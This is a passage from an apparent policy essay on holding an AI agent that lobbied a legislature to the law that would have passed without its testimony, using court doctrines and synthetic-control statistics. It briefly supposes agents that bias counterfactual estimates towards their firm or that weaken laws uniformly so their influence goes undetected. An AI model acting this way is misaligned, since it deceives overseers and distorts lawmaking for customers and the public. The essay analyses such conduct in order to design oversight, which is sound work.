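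King and Zeng prove a general version of the point. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same prediction at the centre of the data. Suppose that each prediction can change by at most L₁ or L₂ for every unit of distance. At a point x, a distance d from the centre, the most the models can disagree is then approximately

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × d.

When models fit the data equally well, their answers can differ more the further the question is from the data. Comparing their fit doesn't help us choose between them, because there are no data near the case in question to test them against.

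King and Zeng's simple check is whether the imagined case lies inside the *convex hull* of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range between the lowest and highest observed values. With two, it is the area inside a band stretched around all the points on a graph. They applied the check to data used to study the effects of democracy. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 were inside the hull, but Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, were outside. When they switched every full democracy to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy, 71.6 per cent of the 5,814 cases (each a country in a given year) fell outside.

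A combination of characteristics can be extreme even if each one is ordinary. In the Canada example, the data include autocracies and countries with Canada's other characteristics, but no autocracy similar enough to Canada. The same could happen with the sign-off bill. Suppose at least one business witness testified on every earlier bill with as much at stake for business. If the agent was the only such witness on this bill, removing it produces a combination that has never occurred, and the records of past votes are little help in estimating the result. If the firm would have sent a human lobbyist instead, the imagined case is like many real ones. Accounting for how people would have responded to the agent's silence can make the estimate easier as well as more realistic.

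An estimate can pass the check and still be unreliable, because the hull can contain regions with no data. An estimate that fails may also still be usable. Critics proposed less strict measures in 2008, and King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that their check may be too cautious if the critics' assumptions hold. They reply that researchers can't test those assumptions with observational data and usually can't be sure of them.

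### Acting on a distribution

Counterfactual binding can still require something of the agent even if there is no fact about what the chamber would have done, because the agent can act on the probabilities of the candidate laws without assuming that one of them is the right one. Similarly, there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, but anyone who gives a fair coin a 0.9 probability of heads has made a mistake and will lose money by betting at those odds.

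The chamber's chances are harder to know than the coin's, but the agent can test its method on bills that no AI tried to influence. It can check whether outcomes it gave a 30 per cent probability happened about 30 per cent of the time. The results are good evidence of how well the method works on the sign-off bill only if that bill resembles those in the test.

The same approach works for cycles. If the chair in the three-bloc chamber would have been equally likely to choose the order that leads to A and the order that leads to B, A and B each get a probability of 0.5.

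Counterfactual binding then needs different wording. It can forbid an action when the probability that the uninfluenced law would have prohibited it is above some limit, instead of telling the agent to obey that law. This also removes the problem with Lewis's ties, because each candidate law, once a court has interpreted it, either prohibits or permits the closure. The two probabilities therefore add up to one, and capping the probability of prohibition at 10 per cent is the same as requiring at least a 90 per cent probability of permission.

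The reply works only if the agent has probabilities it can defend. When a case is very different from those in the data, several models may fit the past equally well but give very different probabilities for A, B and C. The agent then needs a way to decide that doesn't depend on choosing one of the models.

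## How courts already decide what a legislature or another court would have done

Courts have long decided such questions without good models. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, Justice Thomas (2018) traces the practice to 1854, when the highest court of Massachusetts had to consider what the legislature would have wanted once part of a statute turned out to be invalid. Judges in these cases rarely have much data, and they almost never state a probability. They can still reach a decision because of the *burden of proof*, a rule that settles in advance which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open.

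Courts sometimes estimate what would have happened and use the burden of proof to break ties. In other cases, they presume an answer and require strong evidence to overturn it. They may also refuse to estimate, and either repeat the proceeding or ask the court whose opinion they need.

### Would the legislature have passed the rest?

When a court finds part of a statute unconstitutional, it has to decide whether the rest remains in force, a question lawyers call *severability*. The usual test comes from the Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it required established carriers to give workers who lost their jobs a first right to be hired. The Department of Labor could write regulations for the programme, but either house of Congress could cancel them by passing a resolution. In 1983, the Court ruled that Congress could not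 reserve this kind of veto for itself. Fourteen airlines then argued that the whole hiring programme had to be struck down along with the veto.

The Court disagreed. It held that when part of a statute is invalid, the rest survives unless it can't function as a law or it is "evident" that Congress would not have enacted it alone. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants the rest struck down. A clause declaring the parts of a statute separable makes that burden heavier, but the absence of such a clause is not evidence either way. The justices looked at the text of the statute and the record of its passage. The statute set out the duty to hire in such detail that the department had little left to regulate, so Congress had little to veto. In the debates, members had focused on protecting workers and had said little about the veto.

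The Court considered only the statute that would remain after the cut, not what other compromise Congress might have reached. Cutting the exemption from the sign-off bill leaves candidate law B, and if the chamber would not have passed B, the result is C. Severability is therefore a way to choose between B and C, assuming the exemption would have failed. The first section's invented probabilities were 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so on that assumption the probability of B is 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent. At that probability, it is far from evident that the chamber would have rejected B, so a court would keep the duty of sign-off.

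In 1984, Congress set up mandatory sentencing guidelines under which judges raised sentences based on facts that no jury had found. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court (2005) held that this violated the right to a jury trial. To repair the statute, it had to choose between adding a jury to the system and cutting two provisions to make the guidelines advisory.

The Court compared each repair with having no statute at all. It concluded that Congress would have preferred no statute to one with juries added, but would have preferred advisory guidelines to no statute, so it made the guidelines advisory. It relied on the Act's language, history and basic purposes. Congress wanted people who had done similar things to receive similar sentences, and judges learned what offenders had really done partly from reports written after the trial, which a jury would never see. The Court admitted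 that "reasonable minds can, and do, differ" about the result.

This method works for a person with consistent preferences, but it can fail for a legislature. In the three-bloc chamber from the previous section, a majority prefers C (no bill) to A (the bill with the exemption), and a majority prefers B (the bill without it) to C. Comparing each version with no bill therefore favours B, but A would beat B by 40 votes to 20 in a direct vote. An agent that copied the Court's method would first have to check that the members' preferences don't form a cycle.

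### Would the decision have been the same?

Whether the exemption would have passed without the testimony is closer to what courts ask about improper motives. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle. One reason was that he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, which was speech the First Amendment might protect. Another was that he had made obscene gestures at pupils.

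The Supreme Court set out a two-step test, now known as the *same-decision test*. Doyle had to prove that his protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. If he did, the board had to prove that it would more likely than not have let him go anyway. The Court reasoned that the phone call should leave Doyle neither better nor worse off than if he had kept quiet. Counterfactual binding similarly aims to put the agent under the law it would have faced if it had kept quiet.

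On the same day, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, the Court explained how to look for motives in a body with several members. A developer wanted to build racially integrated housing in a Chicago suburb, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Court listed the evidence that judges may consider:

- how heavily the decision falls on one race
- the history behind it and the events leading up to it
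- departures from the usual procedure or the usual criteria
- minutes, reports and what members said at the time

Members might have to testify in extraordinary cases, though legal privilege will often bar their testimony. The developer failed to prove a racial motive, so the village never had to show that it would have decided the same way without one.

*Hunter v. Underwood* (1985) applied the test to lawmaking. Alabama's 1901 constitutional convention had adopted a rule that took the vote from people convicted of crimes "involving moral turpitude". The Supreme Court relied on the convention's records and on historians to find that the delegates had meant to disenfranchise Black citizens. Alabama replied that they had also wanted to keep poor white people from voting. The Court found that the delegates would not have adopted the rule without the racial motive, and struck it down. This was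 fairly easy to establish even eighty years later, because the convention's president had announced in his opening address that the aim was white supremacy, but few legislatures leave such a clear record of their motives.

To apply the test to the sign-off bill, suppose a customer shows that the testimony influenced the vote, perhaps because two members repeated its wording in the debate. The agent would then have to show that the exemption would probably have passed anyway. In the previous section, the chance of that was about 0.30, so the agent would lose. If there were proof that two of the three undecided members who voted yes never heard the testimony, the chance would rise to two-thirds and the agent would win.

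Putting the burden on the agent makes sense insofar as it has a complete log of whom it contacted and what it told them. But the comparison with the school board is imperfect, because the board had to explain its own decision and the agent has to explain the decisions of 60 other people.

"More likely than not" is also a low standard, and courts sometimes require much more in criminal appeals. Under *Chapman v. California* (1967), if a trial violated the defendant's constitutional rights, the prosecution must ordinarily prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation did not contribute to the conviction. So courts can apply very different standards of proof to the same kind of question, depending on how bad a wrong answer would be. A developer could likewise require an agent to be more certain before it disables a safety check than before it closes an account.

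### Chains of events

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under federal control, wanted to undo an arrangement that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The agency in charge had a single director, whom the President could fire only for cause. The Supreme Court held this protection unconstitutional but refused to void everything the directors had done. It sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether the shareholders would have been better off without the protection.

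The shareholders had the burden of showing harm. The Court gave examples of what might count, such as a President trying to fire a director and being blocked by a court, or stating publicly that he would fire the director if the statute allowed it. In November 2021, after leaving office, Donald Trump wrote in a letter that he would have fired the director and sold the government's stake in the companies. The shareholders relied on the letter, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2023. The Court's examples are all things a President might do or say while the director is still in office. An agent should be similarly careful with a member who says after the vote that the testimony made no difference.

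A claim that depends on several steps is also hard to prove, even if each step is probable. Here the shareholders' claim required that the President wanted to remove the director, that the statute stopped him, and that a replacement would have treated the shareholders better. If each of these had a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it (an invented figure), the probability that all three were true would be 0.7³, or about 0.34. The shareholders would then lose even if the government had to disprove the claim, because it would be more likely than not that at least one step was false.

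Similarly, to rely on candidate law A, the agent has to show both that the exemption would have passed and that the court would then have read it broadly.

### The case within a case

When clients sue their lawyers for malpractice, courts estimate what another court would have done. A client whose lawyer missed a deadline must usually prove that she would have won the original case if the lawyer had met it. American lawyers call this the *case within a case*. The second court hears the evidence and arguments that the first court should have heard, and decides whether the client would more likely than not have won. If the lawyer failed to file an appeal, a judge rather than a jury normally decides whether the appeal would have succeeded, because that is a question of law.

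Courts generally ask what a reasonable judge or jury would have done, not how the particular judge in the first case would have voted, and they are reluctant to let that judge testify about it. This means they decide which side had the better case instead of predicting one person's vote.

The agent could treat its own lawsuit in the same way. It would take the customer's brief, replace its own brief with the one the firm's human lawyers would have written, and ask how a reasonable court would read "routine". The agent would no longer need to know one judge's quirks, but it would rely more on its own view of the law, and *Law-Following AI* warns that such views may be unorthodox. The approach also wouldn't work for the chamber, because it relies on the fact that a court can reach a legally wrong result. Whether to exempt routine closures is a policy choice, and a reasonable legislature wasn't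 bound to pass any particular bill.

English courts come closer to acting on a probability distribution. If a client loses the chance to sue because of a solicitor's mistake, the court can award a share of what the claim was worth. In *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958), a widow's solicitors let the time limit for her claim expire. The most she could have won was about £3,000, and the court awarded her £2,000.

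Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), claimants must prove on the balance of probabilities what they would have done with good advice, but the court treats what other people would have done as a chance. For the sign-off bill, the agent would first have to show that its firm would probably have sent a human lobbyist. It could then give a probability for how the chamber would have responded. This division is sensible because the firm can produce its own budgets and plans, while nobody has comparable evidence about the 60 members. However, it suits damages better than permissions, because a court can award part of a sum of money, but the agent must either close an account or leave it open.

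| Approach | Who has to prove what | Evidence courts accept | Equivalent for the sign-off bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severability | Whoever attacks the rest of the statute: that the legislature would not have passed it alone | Text, structure, debates and purposes | Would the chamber have passed the bill without the exemption? |
| Same-decision test | The challenger: that the improper motive played a part. Then the government: that it would have decided the same way | Sequence of events, unusual procedure, members' statements, historians | Would the exemption have passed without the testimony? |
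| *Collins v. Yellen* | The person claiming harm: that the invalid rule caused it | What officials tried to do or said at the time | Would the chair have kept the original order of votes? |
| Case within a case | The client: that a competent lawyer would have won | What the first court should have heard | Would the court have read the exemption broadly on the human lawyers' brief? |

### Presuming an answer

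Several justices now doubt the practice of estimating what Congress would have done. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that stopped states from authorising sports gambling, and refused to keep other parts of the statute. Justice Thomas joined the majority because no party had asked for a different severability test, but he wrote separately to criticise the existing one.

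According to Thomas, Congress probably had no intention about what should happen if courts struck down part of its statute, since it doesn't usually pass laws expecting that. Judges who look for such an intention are likely to substitute their own idea of the best statute. Even if they could discover what Congress would have wanted, it would not be law, because only a text that has passed both houses and gone to the President is law. He also objects that courts end up ruling on provisions nobody in the case had the right to challenge. Early American courts avoided these problems by declining to enforce the invalid part in the case before them and going no further.

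Only some of this applies to counterfactual binding. The uninfluenced law never passed a legislature either, so it has no authority of its own, but it doesn't need any. The agent is bound by the rule its developer built in, or by a real statute requiring that rule, and the rule merely refers to a hypothetical law. Similarly, a contract can set a price based on what a buyer would have paid on a certain date, even if nobody bought anything. The worry about judges' own preferences is harder to answer, because an agent that works for the firm could be similarly biased towards the exemption.

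Kavanaugh (2020) proposed a replacement in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*. Congress had banned most automated calls to mobile phones in 1991. In 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government, which the Court found unconstitutionally favoured one kind of speech. Political consultants wanted the whole ban struck down so that they could make automated calls too. The justices instead voted 7 to 2 to remove the exemption and keep the ban, according to *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE.

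Kavanaugh wrote that asking what Congress would have enacted often leads to "an analytical dead end", because courts are poorly equipped to reconstruct a past Congress's hypothetical intent. If a statute says whether its parts are separable, he would follow the text. If it doesn't, he would presume that they are, provided that the remainder can function as a law. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, so the older test from *Alaska Airlines* remains. In practice the two tests are similar. *Severability First Principles* describes the existing doctrine as a presumption that can be rebutted by showing either that the remainder doesn't work or that the legislature would not have enacted it. Kavanaugh's version leaves little room for the second rebuttal. *Whither Severability After Murphy v NCAA?* (2018) calls the objection to hypothetical intent mostly sound but denies that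 it requires courts to give up the doctrine.

The robocall case closely resembles the sign-off bill, since both involve a general duty and an exemption that has to be removed. But Congress had passed the robocall ban in 1991 without the exemption and kept it that way for 24 years, which was excellent evidence that it would accept the ban without the exemption. The chamber passed the sign-off duty and its exemption together, and the bill might not have passed without the exemption. The presumption favors candidate law B in both cases, although the evidence for that result is much weaker for the sign-off bill.

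In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the President may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Justice Gorsuch agreed, but raised the old question of whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that the President would come to control them. He answered "Maybe", because Congress has also given wide powers to agencies whose heads the President could always fire, but "very possibly not". A 1941 history found that nobody had ever proposed creating the commission without making it independent. The dissent added that in 1935, within weeks of a ruling that upheld such protections, the House amended a bill to give members of the new labour board the same protection. This is unusually good evidence of what a legislature was relying on, but it concerns only one of the many agencies that the decision affects.

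If courts always presume that the rest of a statute should survive, all of their mistakes go in the same direction, a problem that a single case doesn't reveal. *Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power* argues that this has steadily strengthened the President. Congress grants a power and attaches a check to it, a court strikes down the check, and the power survives. Congress can't easily take the power back, because the President can veto the bill. Gorsuch makes the same complaint about *Slaughter*, arguing that a simple majority could grant the power but that taking it back may require a majority large enough to override a veto.

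A developer choosing a presumption for an agent should therefore consider which way the agent will err, as well as how often. If the agent presumes that an exemption it argued for would have failed, it will err by asking humans for unnecessary sign-offs. These cost money, but the firm will notice and can complain. If the agent presumes that the exemption would have passed, its mistakes will all favour the firm, and the affected customers may never find out.

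Legislators could also reduce the guesswork in advance. Congress can state whether the parts of a statute are separable. Similarly, a chamber that has heard an AI's testimony could state in the bill whether the exemption covers the agent that argued for it. The agent would then follow the bill's text instead of guessing. The clause would be of little use if the agent had drafted it, so the members or their own staff would have to write it.

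### Refusing to estimate

For some errors, courts don't ask whether the result would have been different. *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) concerned Terrance Williams, whom a jury had sentenced to death. Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, had approved seeking the death penalty against him. When Williams's case reached the Pennsylvania Supreme Court almost 30 years later, Castille was its chief justice and declined to step aside. The court reinstated the death sentence without dissent.

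The vote was unanimous, so Castille's vote was not decisive, but the US Supreme Court still held that his participation was a *structural error*, which entitles a person to a new hearing whether or not it affected the outcome. Judges deliberate in private, so an outsider can't tell how much one of them influenced the rest. The Court added that a lopsided vote may only mean that the disqualified judge persuaded his colleagues. It ordered a new hearing without him, though it accepted that the remaining judges might still have his views in mind.

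The three-bloc chamber posed the same difficulty, since counting pivotal votes would have missed the testimony's influence on the chair. If the agent followed the approach in *Williams*, it would not try to find out whether its testimony had worked. Taking part in making the exemption would be enough to bar the agent from ever using it.

Such a rule is simple, and it removes the agent's incentives to lobby for its own benefit and to produce a convenient estimate. But it is harsh on an agent whose testimony had no effect, which may be usual if the lobbying experiments are a good guide. A competitor's agent that stayed silent could close routine accounts while this one waited for sign-off. Firms might then keep their agents away from legislatures, and legislators would lose what those agents know.

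Unlike an agent, the Supreme Court in *Williams* could also refuse to estimate because it had something better to offer, a fresh hearing without the disqualified judge. An agent can't order the chamber to vote again, and it still has to follow some law while it waits. Refusing to estimate doesn't settle whether that law is B or C, so the rule has to specify a fallback. If the rule is meant to stop the agent from benefiting, the natural fallback is the bill without the exemption, even if the chamber would in fact have passed nothing.

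### Predicting another court, or asking it

Federal courts in the United States often decide cases under state law, for example when citizens of different states sue each other. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to follow the state's law, including its courts' decisions. If the state's highest court has not yet ruled on a point, the federal court predicts how it would rule, which lawyers call making an *Erie guess*. Judges base the prediction on the highest court's decisions in related cases, rulings by the state's lower courts, and how other states have handled the question. O'Keefe and colleagues compare an agent's prediction of how a court would rule to this practice.

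Erie guesses are valuable evidence of how well courts predict other courts' rulings, because the state court sometimes answers the same question later. In 1964 Judge John R. Brown, of the federal appeals court that then covered Florida, Texas and Alabama, complained that Florida's courts had repeatedly rejected his court's predictions. Florida had begun to let federal courts send it questions directly, and he wrote that his court had not yet guessed right in any of the cases where it had done so. In 1992 Judge Dolores Sloviter described several wrong guesses by federal courts in and around Pennsylvania.

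These accounts don't give an error rate. Judges remember the predictions that embarrassed them, and federal courts refer the hardest questions to state courts, so the referred cases exaggerate how often predictions fail. Many easy predictions are never tested in a state's highest court. Some hard predictions also turn out to be right. In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside a lower federal court's prediction that Louisiana law would let a police officer sue the organiser of a protest at which someone else had injured him, because it wanted the state's highest court to be asked first. In 2022 that court answered that Louisiana law did recognise a duty that could support such a suit, as the lower court had predicted. An agent's developer would need to test predictions statistically on a representative set of cases to learn how often they succeed.

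A court's wrong guess about how another court would rule can be permanent for the people involved. Gerda DeWeerth, a German woman, lost a Monet at the end of the Second World War and later found it in a private collection in New York. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against her because it predicted that New York would require owners to search diligently for stolen art. In 1991 New York's highest court rejected that requirement in another case. DeWeerth asked the federal courts to reopen her case, but in 1994 the appeals court refused, so the ruling against her stood. A wrong guess by an agent could likewise leave a customer without an account long after a court had settled the question.

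A federal court can ask a state's highest court to answer a question of state law instead of guessing the answer. This procedure is called *certification*, and nearly every state allows it. The answer is authoritative, but the state court may decline to give one, and the process takes time. In *McKesson*, almost 17 months passed between the U.S. Supreme Court's order and the Louisiana Supreme Court's answer. Federal courts can usually choose whether to certify, so they can save the procedure for important, unsettled questions.

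An agent could also ask a lawyer or a court before acting. *Law-Following AI* expects future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. A lawyer can only offer another prediction, whereas a state's highest court can settle what the law is. But counterfactual binding requires knowing what a legislature or court would have done without the agent's influence, and neither a lawyer nor a court can easily say. A judge asked how she would have ruled without the agent's brief might not know, and courts are generally unwilling to issue opinions on hypothetical cases.

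It would be better for the firm to ask a court whether the exemption covers arguably routine closures, with human lawyers writing the brief and the agent taking no part. This would produce an actual judgment rather than an estimate of one. But the judgment would be free of the agent's influence only if the court did not rely on the earlier ruling that the agent's brief had helped to produce.

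## Comparing an influenced jurisdiction with uninfluenced ones

Courts in these cases study one legislature or one court at a time. But if the chamber in the sign-off example belongs to an American state, other states may have considered similar bills, and some may have done so without the agent's involvement. What those states enacted is evidence of what the chamber would have done without the testimony.

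It is hard to choose which state to compare with the influenced one. A state with a similar economy may have a different party in power, and one with the same party in power may have hardly any banks. *Synthetic control* avoids having to pick one by using a weighted average of unaffected states, regions or countries to estimate what the affected one would have done. In 2003, Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal combined two Spanish regions in this way to estimate how the Basque Country's economy would have grown without terrorism. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) developed the method further and applied it to a tobacco control programme in California.

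### Building a synthetic state

The researcher first chooses an outcome that she can measure in every state and every year, such as cigarette sales per person or a score for how strict a law is. Call the affected state number 1, and suppose the influence begins after year T₀. Its effect in a later year t is

α₁ₜ = Y₁ₜ − Y₁ₜᴺ,

where Y₁ₜ is the actual outcome and Y₁ₜᴺ is the outcome there would have been without the influence. The first is on record, so the researcher only has to estimate the second.

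She then collects a *donor pool* of J states that the influence did not reach, and gives each donor j a weight wⱼ. No weight may be negative, and together they add up to one. The estimated gap is

α̂₁ₜ = Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ.

She chooses the weights so that the synthetic state resembles the real one before the influence began. If X₁ₘ is the affected state's value for characteristic m (its average income, say, or its outcome in an earlier year), the weights minimise

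Σₘ vₘ(X₁ₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)².

The numbers vₘ give more importance to characteristics that predict the outcome well.

These restrictions on the weights keep the synthetic state within the range of the donors, which protects against the extreme counterfactuals that worried King and Zeng. If the affected state is far outside that range, no weights will produce a good match, and Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method. The weights depend only on data from before the influence, so the researcher can fix them before she knows what result they will give. A developer could make an agent record its donors and weights before the chamber votes, when the agent can't yet tell which choice would suit its firm.

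A good match in the past does not guarantee a good match afterwards. To justify the method, Abadie and colleagues assume that without the influence each state's outcome would follow the model

Yᵢₜᴺ = δₜ + θₜZᵢ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ.

Here δₜ is whatever affects all states equally in year t, Zᵢ is the state's measured characteristics, μᵢ is its unmeasured ones, and εᵢₜ is chance. The effects of the characteristics, θₜ and λₜ, can change from year to year. For laws on account closures, μᵢ might be how much voters distrust banks, which would matter more after a banking scandal. The researcher can't match μᵢ directly, but a mix of donors that tracks the affected state for many years, through scandals and quiet periods, probably has about the same μᵢ. A mix that tracks the state for only a few years could do so by chance. The method therefore needs a record that is long relative to the size of the chance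 fluctuations.

### California's tobacco programme

In 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for health and anti-smoking programmes. Abadie and colleagues used data on cigarette sales from 1970 to 2000, including 19 years before the programme took effect. They left out the District of Columbia and 11 states that had introduced their own large programmes or raised their cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. Only five of the remaining 38 donor states received any weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069).

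The match was close. In 1988 cigarette sales were 90.1 packs per person in California and 91.6 in the synthetic California, whereas the average for all 38 donors was 114.2. By 2000 sales were about 26 packs per person lower in the real California than in the synthetic one.

To find out whether chance could have produced such a gap, the researchers ran *placebo tests*. They pretended that each donor in turn had adopted the programme in 1988, built a synthetic version of it, and measured its gap. Some states' synthetic versions fit poorly even before 1988. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest sales of any donor in every year before the programme, so no mix of other states could reproduce its sales, and a large gap after 1988 would mean little. To allow for this, they divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130,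 the highest of all 39 states.

The placebo p-value is the share of states, including the affected one, with a ratio at least as large as the affected state's. For California it was 1/39, or 0.026. In a stricter comparison, the researchers kept only the 19 donors whose synthetic versions fitted almost as well as California's before 1988. California's fall in sales was still the largest, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

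These figures are the probability that California would come first by chance if every state had been equally likely to adopt the programme. That assumption is rarely true, and it is especially doubtful for lobbying, since a firm sends its agent to legislatures where it expects to win.

### Studies in which law is the outcome

Cigarette sales are a consequence of law, but the agent needs to estimate the law itself. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) does this for another kind of influence, election spending by corporations and unions. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations and unions may spend money independently to influence elections. The decision forced 23 states to drop bans on such spending, while the other states had none. The researchers scored five areas of state policy from 0 to 100 and compared the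 23 states with synthetic versions of them. They used *generalized synthetic control*, which fits one model to all the affected states and estimates the average gap between the real states and their synthetic versions.

From 2010 to 2016, corporate tax rates in the 23 states averaged 2.83 points below those of their synthetic versions, a reduction of about 4 per cent. In the eight states that had banned spending by corporations but not by unions, the gap was 5.55 points. Laws on civil lawsuits also became 2.95 points more favourable to corporations. The researchers found no significant change in laws on abortion, gun control or the government's power to take private land.

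Abortion and gun laws served as a check because corporations have little stake in them. An agent could run the same check with laws its firm never lobbied on. If the influenced state also relaxed its laws on speeding and school meals that year, a new legislative majority is a more likely explanation than the agent's testimony.

But Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, found no economically or statistically significant effect on tax rates, tax breaks for particular firms or tax revenues ten years after *Citizens United*. The effect on tax rates that Gilens and colleagues report is small, so a different period or method could be enough to remove it. Slattery and colleagues studied only taxes, so their findings don't contradict the result for lawsuits. But since two teams disagree about an average over 23 states, an agent should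 put little trust in a gap of a few points in a single state.

### Strictness scores for the sign-off law

Suppose researchers score each state's law on automated account closures from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (very strict). Three donor states have closely matched the chamber's state in the past. The chamber's state now scores 3.

| Donor | Weight | Actual score | Score if the AI had lowered it by 1 |
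|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 6 | 7 without the AI |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 5 without the AI |
| Third | 0.2 | 5 | 6 without the AI |
| Synthetic state | | 5.2 | 6.2 without the AI |

The synthetic score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.2, so the influenced state's law is 2.2 points laxer than expected. But if the AI had also lowered every donor's score by 1 point, the synthetic score without the AI would have been 6.2 and the true gap would be 3.2. Donors that the AI has also influenced are called *contaminated*, and in this example the estimate misses almost a third of the effect because of them.

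Wei (2026), in *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*, writes this as an equation. If τ is the AI's effect on the influenced state and sⱼ is its effect on donor j, then

observed gap = mismatch + τ − Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ,

where the mismatch is the gap there would have been without any AI influence. In the example the mismatch is zero and each sⱼ is −1, so −2.2 = τ + 1 and τ = −3.2.

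The equation also shows why better weights can't solve the problem. If the AI lowered the outcome in the influenced state and every donor by one more point, τ and the weighted average of the sⱼ would change by the same amount, because the weights add up to one, and the observed gap would stay the same. An agent that weakened the law equally in every state would therefore appear to have had no effect anywhere. The placebo tests would not reveal it either, since they also measure only differences between states.

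The number of donors also limits the strength of the evidence, because with J donors the smallest possible placebo p-value is 1/(J + 1). With three donors it is 1 in 4, so even a huge gap would be weak evidence. With 19 it is 1 in 20. Using all 49 other American states would lower it only to 1 in 50, and that assumes the AI has influenced none of them.

### An agent that works everywhere

The number of uninfluenced donor states depends on what counts as influence. Under the narrow definition used for the sign-off bill, a state can still be a donor if the agent only manages accounts there, or if only other firms' agents have testified there. If the definition instead covered the contributions of every agent built on the same model, there might soon be no donors left.

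Even under the narrow meaning, a firm with customers in 40 states has a reason to send its agent to 40 legislatures. The agent will probably reach them at different times, however, because bills come up in different years. A state that hears its testimony in 2028 can serve as a donor for one that heard it in 2026 until then. (A developer could also keep the agent out of some legislatures on purpose.)

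The simplest response to contamination is to use only donors with little exposure to the agent. According to *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026), spillovers often reach only some donors, so researchers should consider exposure when choosing them. But each excluded donor raises the smallest possible p-value and may make the match worse.

Researchers can instead keep the exposed donors and correct for their exposure. *Control VAR* (2025) shows that a spillover shrinks the estimated effect in proportion to the share of the effect that reaches the donors. If donors differ in exposure, researchers can compare them to work out the full effect. Suppose the gap is 2 points against a fully exposed donor and 2.5 points against one that is half as exposed. If the gap changes linearly with exposure, the gap against an unexposed donor would be 3 points.

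This requires knowing how exposed each donor is. In its application, *Control VAR* bases exposure on distance from Alaska, which makes Washington the most exposed donor and Minnesota the least. Distance can be a poor guide to exposure. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) simulates a policy in 200 American counties, with effects that spread to counties sharing a border. When it classifies counties by whether their centres lie within 30 or 60 kilometres of an affected one, it counts some contaminated counties as clean.

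An agent has an advantage over an outside researcher here because its logs can show where it testified and whom it contacted, though not where its arguments spread afterwards.

### States that copy one another

Legislatures often borrow laws from each other. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traced 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictors of whether a state would adopt a policy were whether nearby states already had and how similar their voters' preferences were. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it, and policies have spread faster.

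Copying between states is a problem for synthetic control. The states that most resemble the influenced state would make the best donors, but they are also the most likely to copy its new law. A researcher should therefore expect more contamination from donors that matched the influenced state more closely before the influence.

States sometimes copy each other's AI legislation directly. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that a Massachusetts bill on advanced AI models, S. 2630, reproduces the text adopted in California. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that follows the requirements of California and New York and adds outside audits from 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole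 country. A company that thinks this way has good reason to concentrate its lobbying on the states that others imitate. Copying also crosses national borders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same four measures for developers of advanced models recurring in American and foreign legislation, so using foreign countries as donors may not help much.

Copying affected the California tobacco study too. After early reports of success, Massachusetts, Arizona and Oregon adopted similar programmes. Abadie and colleagues dropped these states from the comparison, and they ended their data in 2000 because so many others were about to follow. An earlier study had compared California with the rest of the country, including the states that copied it. It estimated that the programme had reduced sales by about 14 packs per person by 1997, whereas the synthetic control estimate was 24. Abadie and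 colleagues think that including the copying states explains part of the difference.

However, dropping every state that later passed a similar law would be a mistake for the sign-off bill. Some states may have exempted routine closures because they copied the chamber. Others may have reached the same exemption independently, and these are the best evidence for candidate law A, under which the chamber would have passed the exemption anyway. If the agent removed both groups, only states without the exemption would remain, and the comparison would favour B or C regardless of what had happened.

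The text of the laws can help separate the two groups. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties organisation, compares texts to trace how AI bills reuse language from other bills and model bills. The agent could search other states' exemptions for phrases from its own testimony or from the chamber's amendment. A match would suggest copying, unless the phrase is older than the testimony. The lack of a match is weaker evidence, because a legislator can borrow an idea and have her staff word it differently.

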